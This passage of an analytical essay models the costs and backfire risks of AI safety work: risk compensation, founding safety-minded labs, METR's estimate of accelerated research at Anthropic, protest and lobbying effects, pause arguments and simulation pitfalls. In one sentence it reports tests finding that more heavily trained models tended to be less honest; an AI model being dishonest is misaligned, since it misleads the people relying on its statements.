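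Stafford and colleagues derive risk compensation from theory but don't estimate its size, so any value of k is currently a guess. Evidence about developers' decisions could narrow the range. The value of k is high if developers repeatedly cite a new safeguard as the reason for releasing a system they had held back, test for less time once they have the safeguard, or move computing power from safety research to capabilities research after a safety success.

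k also depends on the rules that developers follow. If a company releases any system below a fixed level of risk, and is already at that level, it will offset the whole of a safety gain by taking more risk, so k is 100%. If a law requires particular safeguards however safe the system seems, the company can offset less of the gain, and k is lower.

### The case for and against safety-minded developers

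Inside an AI company, the same act often does both good and harm. For example, a careful person who starts a company gains some control over a powerful technology but also adds a competitor.

Shane Legg was writing about the dangers of superhuman machines before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Distrust of existing developers then helped produce two more. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they did not want Google alone to control such machines. Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI, partly over its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021.

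If the teams in the race model are fully hostile and know nothing about each other's capability, adding a fifth team raises the risk from 75% to 80% when µ is 1. To cancel that increase, the new team would have to reduce enmity among all the teams by a fifth. There is little sign of such a reduction in the history of these companies. But the model treats all teams alike, so it leaves out the main argument for founding a careful one.

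Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who don't. Careful people there can study the strongest systems, show rivals which precautions are practical, and warn the public with more authority. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

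Anthropic has also opened itself to some scrutiny. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it reports how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also says it will give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. It would expect these numbers to change if developers coordinated on a slower pace. Teams in the race model reason the same way, with each waiting for the others to slow down because it would lose if it slowed down alone.

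The objection is that this reasoning excuses almost anything. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI that it warns could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks in *AISN #86* (2026).

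The signatures are weak evidence about whether Anthropic does more good than harm. Signatories include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fears extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who became known for urging faster AI development. They can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading but disagree about whether the world would be safer had it never existed. The charge about reputation is more useful to a modeller because it describes a way of causing harm that most estimates leave out. For instance, the Center for AI Safety's field-building model has no term for the investors and engineers that a safety team's reputation attracts to its employer.

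### Measuring the pace inside Anthropic

Better evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems and had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks up to late October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was now about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

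METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and some of the extra progress comes from the added computing power.

The harm Anthropic does by speeding up its research depends on how much sooner dangerous AI arrives than it otherwise would have. After a year at twice its old pace, the company is a year ahead of its old trend. But rivals also use AI to do research, and if they would have reached the same point three months later, Anthropic has brought dangerous AI forward by only three months.

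The finding matters more for estimating the harm from each lost week. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Weeks lost now may then be among the last before superintelligence, when safety research is likely to be most valuable. A modeller who assumed that each lost year added one percentage point of risk for work done in 2018 should probably assume more for work done today.

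Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. The redactions may well be a sincere attempt to limit spillover, but they also protect the company's lead. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company considered a factor above two plausible in the private version of that report. A modeller should therefore be wary of a company's own figures for its effect on the race.

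METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have provided some of the best available evidence on k. Anthropic ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is roughly twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models. In a cost-effectiveness model, such a threshold makes a developer safer only to the extent that crossing it changes what the developer does.

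### Entering a company in the model

The effect of founding a safety-minded company, or of keeping one at the frontier, has four main parts:

net reduction in risk = L × D − A − (1 − L) × R

L is the chance that this company builds the first dangerous system. D is how much lower the risk is if this company builds it instead of the developer it displaced. A is the harm from acceleration. R is how much riskier the other developers become because they have one more competitor.

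Suppose L is 25%, D is two percentage points (200 basis points) and R is 40 basis points. If the company brings dangerous AI forward by three months and each lost year adds one percentage point of risk, A is 25 basis points. The net effect is 50 − 25 − 30 = −5 basis points, so the work slightly increases risk.

| Change to the assumptions | Net reduction in risk (basis points) |
|---|---|
| None | −5 |
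| The company is three points safer than the developer it displaced, not two | 20 |
| It brings AI forward by one month, not three | 12 |
| A lost year adds three points of risk, not one | −55 |
| Rivals copy its precautions and become 20 basis points safer | 40 |

All of these assumptions are defensible, which is why informed people disagree about whether Anthropic should exist. R deserves more attention than it gets, because even its sign is uncertain. Supporters expect rivals to copy a careful company, while critics expect rivals to cut corners to beat it.

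Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that a careful company's lead doesn't guarantee a safer race, because the danger depends on the size of the gap. A laggard that is far behind gives up, and one that doesn't much mind losing stays cautious. The dangerous laggard is hostile and close enough to win by taking risks, and it may become safer if it catches up.

### Entering a single job or grant

Someone deciding whether to join a company has to compare themselves with whoever would otherwise get the job:

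net reduction in risk = (safety gain − replacement's safety gain) × (1 − k) − (acceleration harm − replacement's acceleration harm)

One way to estimate the acceleration is to use the formula in Tadepalli's analysis, in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With this formula, 1% more research labour gives about 0.55% more progress. At a developer with 2,000 equally productive researchers, one more researcher adds 0.05% to the labour and about 0.028% to the pace of progress, or about a tenth of a day over a year. If that developer sets the pace for the whole field, and a lost year adds one percentage point of risk, the extra researcher adds about 0.028 basis points of risk.

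The next table uses thousandths of a basis point, so the engineer's harm for one year is 28. It assumes that a safety researcher achieves a safety gain of 20 and speeds AI up about a tenth as much as an engineer does. It also assumes that an engineer who joins to influence the company achieves a safety gain of 4, and that k is 40%.

| One year's work | Safety gain beyond the replacement's | After risk compensation | Extra acceleration harm | Net reduction in risk |
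|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher, replacement 70% as good | 6 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Safety researcher, post otherwise empty | 20 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Engineer, replacement nearly as good | 4 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Engineer, replacement much weaker | 4 | 2.4 | 5 | −2.6 |

The sign of the estimate is fairly robust for safety researchers but fragile for engineers. If k were 80%, the safety jobs would still be slightly positive, at 1.2 and 1, but both engineering jobs would be harmful. The engineering jobs would also be harmful if k stayed at 40% and a lost year added three points of risk. An average engineer can reasonably argue that someone else would do the job anyway, but that argument is weak for a brilliant engineer, who would speed up the company much more than a replacement would.

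The objection that safety teams improve a company's reputation could overturn the result for safety researchers. Suppose a company's safety team reassures one engineer enough to join, and that engineer would otherwise have stayed out of AI. The engineer adds 0.028 basis points of harm a year, about as much as three safety researchers remove if their posts would otherwise have been empty. If the engineer would have joined a rival developer instead, most of this added harm disappears, so a modeller needs to know where the company's recruits would otherwise have gone.

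Replaceability matters for investments as it does for jobs, and Anthropic's investors have become much easier to replace. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the company raised more than $81 billion in its November share sale. An investor who put in $10 million supplied about 0.01% of that, and others would almost certainly have bought the shares instead. The same sum in 2021, when the company was new and had few backers, could have done far more good or harm.

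## Estimating backfire from advocacy and policy work

Campaigners put pressure on AI companies from outside, through voters and governments. They can do harm by provoking a backlash against their cause, by winning a law that makes AI more dangerous, or by convincing investors or officials that AI is powerful enough to deserve more of their money.

Each of these harms needs its own probability because each depends differently on whether the campaign succeeds. A skilful campaign is less likely to provoke a backlash but more likely to pass its law, so it does more damage if the law is bad. Publicity for AI can do damage whether the campaign wins or loses.

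Estimating the harm from a law also requires a model of the law's effects. Opinion polls can show whether a march won people over, but not whether the law the marchers wanted would push AI research into countries with weaker rules.

### What protests do to votes and opinion

Much of the evidence on backlash comes from protests. Researchers can't simply compare places that had protests with places that didn't, because people protest where a cause is already popular. Michael Dickens, in *Do Protests Work?*, therefore reviewed only natural experiments, in which chance affects where protests are large. Most of them rely on rain, which keeps people at home. If protests win votes, the cause should do worse in counties where it rained unexpectedly on the day of the protest. Dickens had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests about AI, and admits he hopes protests work.

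*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used this method to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement whose rallies across the United States on April 15, 2009 drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people. Where an extra 0.1% of the population protested, the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections rose by 1.9 percentage points. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. The researchers repeated the analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none of those dates produced as large a cumulative effect.

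Whether advocacy helps or backfires can depend on its tactics. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examines Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. In 1968, however, violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5–7.9%, probably enough to decide the election. Wasow attributes the difference largely to news coverage, which focused on civil rights after peaceful protests and on law and order after violent ones. Only the estimate for violent protests uses rainfall to separate causation from correlation, so the estimate for peaceful protests is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

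Dickens's review covers five natural experiments:

| Protests | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share up 1.6 points | Covers one partisan movement |
| Women's March, 2017 | Women candidates' vote share up 2.5 points | Rain didn't predict attendance, so the researchers combined other weather measures |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Public support up 0.9 points | The result could be chance |
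| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | Rain a month before the protests "predicted" almost the same effect |
| Violent civil rights protests | Democratic share of the white vote down 5.6 points | Says nothing about peaceful protests |

Dickens pooled the Tea Party, Women's March and Earth Day results and found an average gain in votes of 1.59 points, with only a 0.2% chance that a similar protest would backfire. That estimate accounts for differences between protests but not for uncertainty in the average (a standard error of 0.48 points), which raises the chance to about 1.5%. When Dickens looked at support for the protesters' goals instead of votes, the chance of a negative effect was 18%, and the same correction raises it to about 23%. Researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished. To test how much this could matter, Dickens added an imaginary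 study with no effect for each real one, which halved the average gain in votes.

These studies are weaker evidence about AI than their numbers make them seem. A comparison between rainy and dry counties can't detect a national backlash. If television coverage of a protest annoyed voters everywhere equally, votes would shift by the same amount in both groups of counties, and the study would find no harm.

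The Tea Party also succeeded by helping one party. An AI campaign that won over Democrats but lost Republicans could look just as successful by this measure, although it would cause the polarization that many AI safety advocates fear. The Women's March is more encouraging, because women candidates from both parties gained votes.

Finally, all these movements were large enough to hold protests nationwide, so their ideas were already fairly popular. Tea Party rallies introduced local organisers to each other, and those organisers founded groups that continued the work. A protest by a few dozen people worried about AI may have no lasting effect. For a peaceful AI protest, 1.5% is therefore best treated as the minimum chance of backlash, and about 20% is probably a better starting point.

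### Small protests and alarming messages

Critics of AI protests worry that a small or disruptive group will make the cause look extreme. Research on climate protests gives this worry some support. *Pillar 2 Political Actors* describes a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in Germany, in which disruptive tactics such as road blockades reduced climate awareness and support for protests. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) reports that disruption raised awareness but risked a backlash.

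The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication reviewed 50 recent studies and found, according to Grist, that protests tend to move news coverage and public opinion towards the climate cause and don't appear to backfire even when they are disruptive. The research group Social Change Lab also found no backfire when it surveyed the British public before and after disruptive climate protests. But a critic of the group's work argued in the comments on *Protest Movements* that people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

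Some of this disagreement arises because studies measure different things. People can dislike protesters who block a road and still support the law those protesters want. A cost-effectiveness model should use the effect on support for the law, so studies that measure only sympathy for the protesters will tend to overstate the harm. Small protests also reach few people unless the news covers them, so they most likely have no effect. Dickens found no natural experiments on small protests, so both sides rely mostly on judgement.

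The effect of advocacy depends on its message as well as its tactics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings about extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public, because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These are mainly reasons to expect people to ignore the message, which a modeller should count as no effect rather than as backfire.

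A message that backfires with one audience can work on another. *Extinction Risk Is Not the Right First Sentence* makes a similar case against using extinction to build public pressure, but acknowledges that ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, won over more than a hundred British parliamentarians by talking about extinction. A model of a campaign that both briefs politicians and advertises to the public therefore needs to estimate the chance of backlash separately for each audience.

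Opposition can also appear long after a campaign has won. *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach?* (2026), which lgonza co-wrote, compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, several of them about climate change. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously in 2008, but from 2021 a group of Conservative MPs organised against net-zero policies and gathered about 50 supporters. It is hard to say how much the earlier victory contributed to this opposition, but a study that stopped at the next election would have missed any such effect.

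### The argument that a pause would backfire

A campaign for a pause in AI development could win public support and still raise risk. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose distinguishes the pause that campaigners would design from the one governments would adopt. Belrose expects a real pause to leave out some countries, because each has a lot to gain by staying out. Belrose also expects it to leave out hardware, because the same chips have many other uses.

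Such a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, then the leading model. Belrose thinks that safety research depends on trial and error, and that it achieved little before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study. The least cautious developers would move to countries outside the pause or work illegally. *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the 2023 debate, makes the related point that a badly enforced pause would mostly hold back the companies that care most about safety, because they are the most likely to obey it.

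Belrose also warns of a hardware overhang. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(10 ÷ 2.5) = 16 during a ten-year pause. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could quickly build much stronger systems and would have little time to correct mistakes. A shorter pause would create a much smaller overhang, since computing power per dollar would grow by only 15% in six months and about 74% in two years. A pause would also reduce demand for AI chips, which would probably slow their improvement.

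Belrose puts the burden of proof on people who want a pause, since governments don't pause most technologies. One reader replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, so anyone who thinks AI has a significant chance has already met that burden. The reader thought the real question was whether other countries would join. Another critic defended a pause as a stopgap that would make stronger international rules possible. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't mean a global agreement will follow, and asked whether a pause without one would be worse than no pause.

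A model can represent this disagreement directly:

reduction in risk = j × benefit if other countries join − (1 − j) × harm if they don't

Here j is the chance that the other countries join. Suppose an international pause would lower catastrophe risk by 300 basis points and a partial one would raise it by 100. The pause then breaks even when j is 25%. But Belrose thinks even a global pause would do more harm than good, because a body powerful enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. If Belrose is right, both outcomes are harmful, so no value of j justifies the pause.

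No government has since imposed such a pause, so Belrose's predictions about one remain untested. But some of the assumptions behind them look weaker now. Belrose found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much better aligned, but in the later MASK tests, models trained with more computing power tended to be less honest. Belrose also expected AI to improve gradually unless a pause interfered, which METR's findings on Anthropic's acceleration make less safe to assume. If progress will be abrupt anyway, an abrupt end to a pause adds less danger. However, researchers needed a range of models to discover the honesty problem, which supports Belrose's view that safety research benefits from access to stronger systems.

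Many campaigns now ask for something narrower than a pause. In March 2026, British MPs from several parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. lgonza reported in May that the House of Commons had not yet considered it. Most of Belrose's objections hardly apply to this proposal, because safety researchers could keep working with new models and no overhang would build up in normal times. Its main dangers are that a government might abuse the power or use it too late. Someone who gives an AI pause a 60% chance of doing harm therefore has no reason to use the same figure for emergency powers.

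### Publicity for AI

We have very little evidence on how much money and talent AI campaigns attract to the technology they warn about, but the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic shows that this can happen. Warnings may also lead governments to pursue the technology. ControlAI's statement for parliamentarians warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and an official could conclude that their country should build such AI before a rival does.

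A modeller can estimate this harm in the same way as capabilities spillover. The estimate should be lower for a campaign today than for one in 2010, because most investors already know that AI might be powerful. A government that has so far paid little attention to AI could still be an exception.

### Published models of AI advocacy

The published models of AI advocacy have little or no room for these harms. *Writing Your Representatives*, also by Dickens, estimates the cost of changing a vote by contacting legislators. It starts from two randomised experiments in state legislatures. In New Hampshire, an average of three emails to each legislator raised support for a bill by 20 percentage points. In Michigan, an average of 22 phone calls raised it by 12 points. The model multiplies

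change in votes per message × number of legislators × chance of a different outcome per 1% of votes

and adjusts the result for the larger number of messages that members of Congress receive. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, changing the outcome of one vote in Congress takes about 2.2 million messages. Dickens puts the cost at $58 million and would probably pay it for a national version of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, two state laws on AI safety. But the formula has no term for harm. It stops at the vote, and the judgement that the law is a good one comes from outside the model.

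Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, examined Eric Neyman's estimate of how much donations could help Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Neyman assumed that each extra vote costs $300. With 90,000 voters, moving the result by one percentage point would take 900 votes, or $270,000. Neyman treated early donations as twice as effective, then reduced their estimated effect by 10% because they might prompt opponents of AI regulation to spend more. Together, these adjustments lower the cost to $150,000.

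Dickens thought 10% was too low but had no evidence for a better number. A percentage discount is also unsuitable if opponents could react strongly. If each early dollar is worth two ordinary dollars but leads opponents to spend five dollars that are half as effective as ordinary ones, their spending is worth $2.50 and the donation loses Bores votes. The model ends on election day, so it can't include harm from a bad law or from publicity for AI.

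The comparison of British campaigns counts signatures. ControlAI, with about three staff working on Parliament, gained 125 in 16 months, or 94 a year, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 a year. lgonza concludes that ControlAI is probably among the best uses of money for people worried about extinction, though both co-authors belong to a community that works with ControlAI. Counting signatures can't detect backlash. Roughly half the politicians ControlAI met who weren't already supporters went on to sign, but the rest are counted the same whether they came away hostile or merely unconvinced. The comparison also doesn't estimate how much each signature lowers risk.

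### A worked estimate for a campaign

A model of advocacy can include all three harms:

net reduction in risk = change in the chance that the law passes × average benefit of the law − harm from publicity

Suppose volunteers send Congress 19,000 messages in favour of a licensing law for AI developers. At the cost per message implied by Dickens's figures, their time is worth about $500,000. The messages have an 80% chance of helping, in which case they raise the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, Dickens's estimate for a campaign of this size. They also have a 20% chance of causing a backlash that lowers the law's chance of passing by 1.5 points. The average change is (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 1.5) = 0.5 points.

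In a separate model, the law has a 65% chance of lowering catastrophe risk by 100 basis points and a 35% chance of raising it by 80. The average benefit is 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 80 = 37 basis points, and 0.5% of that is 0.185 basis points.

Finally, the publicity has a 10% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by a day. If each lost year adds 100 basis points of risk, a lost day adds 0.27 basis points, so the average harm is about 0.03 basis points. The campaign therefore lowers risk by about 0.16 basis points, at a cost of around $3.2 million per basis point. A model with the same chances of success but no harms would put the reduction at 0.52 basis points, more than three times as much.

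Before publicity, the campaign and the law can combine in four ways:

| Effect of the campaign | Effect of the law | Probability | Change in risk (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps it pass | Good | 52% | −1.0 |
| Helps it pass | Bad | 28% | +0.8 |
| Backlash | Good | 13% | +1.5 |
| Backlash | Bad | 7% | −1.2 |

The campaign has a 41% chance (28% + 13%) of raising risk, although the chance of backlash is only 20% and the chance of a bad law is only 35%. In a tool with separate backfire parameters, the modeller would enter a 59% probability of a good effect and a relative harm of about 1. If a backlash would also hurt other groups' AI laws, the modeller should add that loss.

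The table also shows why a model can't simply include the chance of backlash in a general discount for harm. A backlash against a bad law lowers risk, so someone who expects the law to do harm on average should hope the campaign fails.

The campaigners could improve these odds by testing their messages or redrafting the law. Cutting the chance of backlash from 20% to 10% would add about 0.09 basis points to the expected benefit, and raising the law's chance of doing good from 65% to 75% would add about the same. But if the law had only a 45% chance of doing good, its average benefit would be one basis point, and better messages would add almost nothing to the expected benefit until someone improved the law.

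## Testing how far the backfire assumptions move the result

The letter-writing campaign costs about $3.2 million per basis point of risk reduction, but that figure depends on guesses that another modeller could reasonably have made differently. Sensitivity analysis shows how much those guesses matter. The modeller changes an input, runs the model again and sees how far the result moves. Changing one input at a time isn't enough for backfire, because the model multiplies the chance of harm by the size of the harm and the value of the future at stake.

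### Twelve versions of one project

In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy asked whether spending $100 million on existential risk would beat other causes if only people living in the next 120 to 180 years counted. She tried twelve scenarios that varied four inputs: the probability of any effect, the probability of a good effect, the relative harm, and the size of a success in basis points per $1 billion. The last column gives the average number of healthy life-years saved per $1,000.

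| Scenario | Any effect | Good effect | Relative harm | Size of a success | Life-years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.1–1 | 0.5–5 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 0.1–1 | 1–10 | 47 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.1–0.6 | 0.5–5 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.1–0.6 | 0.5–5 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 0.1–0.6 | 1–10 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 0.1–0.6 | 1–10 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 0.1–0.6 | 5–15 | 844 |
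| 8 | 90% | 55% | 0.1–0.6 | 5–15 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 0.1–1 | 50–150 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 0.1–0.6 | 50–150 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 0.1–0.6 | 500–1,000 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 0.1–1 | 500–1,000 | 6,320 |

For comparison, malaria nets save 19.1 healthy life-years per $1,000. Duffy considers scenarios 10 to 12 implausible because they assume far larger effects than even optimistic researchers expect.

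Most of these results are easy to check by hand. With eight billion people and 150 years at stake, lowering risk by one basis point saves 0.0001 × 8 billion × 150 = 120 million life-years. If that reduction costs $1 billion, it saves 120 life-years per $1,000. Scenario 7 lowers risk by an average of 7.2 basis points per $1 billion, so it should save about 860 life-years per $1,000, compared with 844 in the model.

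Three pairs of scenarios differ only in the probability of a good effect:

| Scenarios | 90% chance of a good effect | 55% chance | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 188 | 88 | 53% |
| 6 and 5 | 374 | 200 | 47% |
| 7 and 8 | 844 | 422 | 50% |

Raising the chance of harm from 10% to 45% therefore cuts the value by about half, mostly because there are fewer successes. The relative harm in these scenarios averages about 0.28, so the bracketed term in the backfire formula, q − (1 − q) × r, falls from 0.87 to 0.42, or by 52%. If the extra failures had done nothing instead of doing harm, the term would still have fallen by 40%.

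The higher chance of harm does not make the project worse than malaria nets in any of the three pairs. Scenario 4 is about ten times as cost-effective as the nets, and scenario 3 is about five times as cost-effective. Duffy treats causes as competitive with each other if their cost-effectiveness is within a factor of ten, so by her standard the difference between these two scenarios hardly matters.

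### Removing the cap on harm

These results are reassuring partly because Duffy assumes that a backfire is never larger than a success. The lowest probability she uses for a good effect is 55%, so even when a backfire is as large as a success, the bracket is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, and no scenario can have a negative average. She lists this among the assumptions that favour spending on existential risk.

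Without the cap, scenario 3 breaks even at a relative harm of 0.55 ÷ 0.45 = 1.22 and does net harm above that. It is less cost-effective than malaria nets once relative harm exceeds about 1.02. The next table gives the formula's results, in life-years per $1,000, for a project like scenarios 3 and 4 with a wider range of values for both backfire inputs.

| Probability of a good effect | Relative harm 0.3 | Relative harm 1 | Relative harm 3 |
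|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 187 | 172 | 129 |
| 70% | 131 | 86 | −43 |
| 55% | 89 | 21 | −172 |
| 40% | 47 | −43 | −300 |

Cutting the probability of a good effect from 90% to 55% reduces the project's value by about half when relative harm is 0.3, and by 88% when it is 1. When relative harm is 3, the same cut makes the project harmful. Someone who started from scenario 4 and changed one input at a time would see only the top row and the left-hand column, where every result is positive.

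The right-hand column is also relevant to readers who aren't pessimists. A 10% chance of a backfire ten times as large as a success would raise scenario 3's average relative harm to 1.25, just above the break-even point. The letter-writing campaign is also close to breaking even, with a 59% probability of a good effect and a relative harm of about 1.

Analysts often rank inputs by how far each one moves the result. In Duffy's scenarios, the size of a success would rank first, because its average varies more than 350-fold, and the probability of a good effect would rank near the bottom. That ranking is useful for comparing safety work with malaria nets, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know whether the work helps at all, because the size of a success can't change the sign of the result.

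The same distinction limits a lesson that Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, drew from the scenarios. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) argued that projects with very large effects can withstand a decent chance of backfire, but that this chance is extremely important for projects of realistic size. Most real projects would be in the second group, because researchers typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points per $1 billion. Clatterbuck is right that a large effect can keep a project ahead of the alternatives, but only as long as the average stays positive. Scenario 12 has a 45% chance of harm if it has any effect, and still scores about 330 times as high as malaria nets. With a relative harm of 3, it would score about −14,000, far worse than any of the smaller projects.

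### When harm is most likely where the stakes are highest

The 2023 cross-cause model draws most of its inputs independently, so a backfire is no more likely in draws where the future is unusually valuable than in others. Rethink Priorities warned that this independence could be decisive, because projects' expected value might be massively negative if they were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would colonise space quickly.

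A small example shows why. Suppose a project is certain to change the risk of extinction by a small, fixed amount, with a 70% chance of lowering it and a 30% chance of raising it. The future is worth 1 unit with 99% probability and 1,000 units with 1% probability, so its average value is 0.99 + 10 = 10.99. If harm is equally likely in both futures, the expected effect, per unit of change in risk, is

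10.99 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 4.4

Now suppose the chance of harm is 80% if the future is large. To keep the overall chance at 30%, it must be (0.3 − 0.01 × 0.8) ÷ 0.99 = 29.5% if the future is small. The two futures then contribute

- large: 0.01 × 1,000 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −6
- small: 0.99 × 1 × (0.705 − 0.295) = 0.4

The total is about −5.6, so the project is now bad instead of good, even though the overall chance of harm, the size of the harm and the average value of the future have not changed.

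| Chance of harm if the future is large | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4 |
| 30% | 4.4 |
| 52% | 0 |
| 80% | −5.6 |

An expert's overall estimate of 30% is compatible with every row, because the large future is so unlikely that what happens there barely affects the estimate. Yet the large future accounts for 91% of the value.

Real models can have much larger gaps between futures. Clatterbuck describes work by a colleague, Arvo Muñoz Morán, that combines different assumptions about future risk and growth. If risk falls sharply after the present century or so and civilisation then expands through space, the future is worth 110 million times as much as it would be with constant risk and no growth. If the large future in the example were worth that many times as much as the small one, the small one would hardly count, and the project would be harmful on average whenever a backfire was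 more likely than not in the large future.

Such a link could as easily run in either direction. A civilisation that spreads through space probably needs very advanced AI, so the worlds with large futures may also be the ones where AI improves fastest. Capabilities spillover could do more damage in those worlds, because each lost week of preparation would matter more, but good safety research would also matter more. Rethink Priorities didn't propose a mechanism and thought that independence might be the best available assumption until somebody did. Independence is a reasonable default, but a modeller should still report how strong the link would have to be to reverse the result, which in this example means a 52% chance of harm in the large future.

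Counting only the next few generations, as Duffy does, avoids most of this problem. But another correlation matters even over a short period, because harm may be more severe in the situations where it is more likely.

Suppose an AI policy campaign has an equal chance of taking place in a calm political climate or a heated one. In a calm climate it has a 90% chance of a good effect and a relative harm of 0.3. In a heated one, where opponents are ready to organise against it, the figures are 50% and 3. A modeller who averages each input separately will enter 70% and 1.65. If a success lowers risk by 100 basis points, the formula then gives an expected reduction of 20.5. The correct calculation works out each climate first:

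- calm: 90 − 0.1 × 30 = 87 basis points
- heated: 50 − 0.5 × 300 = −100 basis points

The average is −6.5, so the campaign raises risk. This mistake is easy to make with any tool that asks for a single probability of a good effect and a single relative harm. The simulation can avoid it by drawing the political climate first and then using the inputs for that climate. Experts also find it easier to say how a campaign would go in a particular climate than to estimate a correlation coefficient. Modeling each climate separately is also useful to campaigners, who may be able to wait for a calmer year.

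### When the simulation contains too few catastrophes

A simulation can give the wrong sign even when all its inputs are right. The 2023 model's long-run averages kept changing sign because each batch of 150,000 runs contained a different number of rare events.

Suppose a project has an expected benefit of 0.2 basis points and an expected harm of 0.1. In a batch of 150,000 runs, it averts an average of 150,000 × 0.00002 = 3 catastrophes and causes an average of 1.5. The project is clearly good, but a single batch might show two averted and three caused. Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The standard deviation is therefore 1.7 for the number averted and 1.2 for the number caused. Adding up the probabilities of every combination with more catastrophes caused than averted gives a 17% chance that a batch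 shows net harm. Another 15% of batches show no net effect.

This calculation treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If the future is instead worth either 1 or 1,000 units, as before, 96% of batches contain no run in which the project averts or causes a catastrophe in a 1,000-unit future, so they miss 91% of the project's expected value. In the other 4%, one or two runs determine the whole result.

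Quadrupling the number of runs only halves the standard error, which measures how much the average varies between batches. The next table shows how many runs each method needs for this project's standard error to be 10% of the true average.

| Method | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Simulate catastrophes, with every future worth the same | 30 million |
| Simulate catastrophes, with futures worth 1 or 1,000 | 2.5 billion |
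| The same, but set half the runs in the large future and correct for it | 50 million |
| Calculate the change in risk exactly and simulate only the future's value | 8,200 |

The 2.5 billion in the second row fits Rethink Priorities' experience that its averages settled only after billions of runs. The third method, importance sampling, draws the large future 50% of the time instead of 1%. To correct for this, it multiplies each result from the large future by 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 and each result from the small future by 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98.

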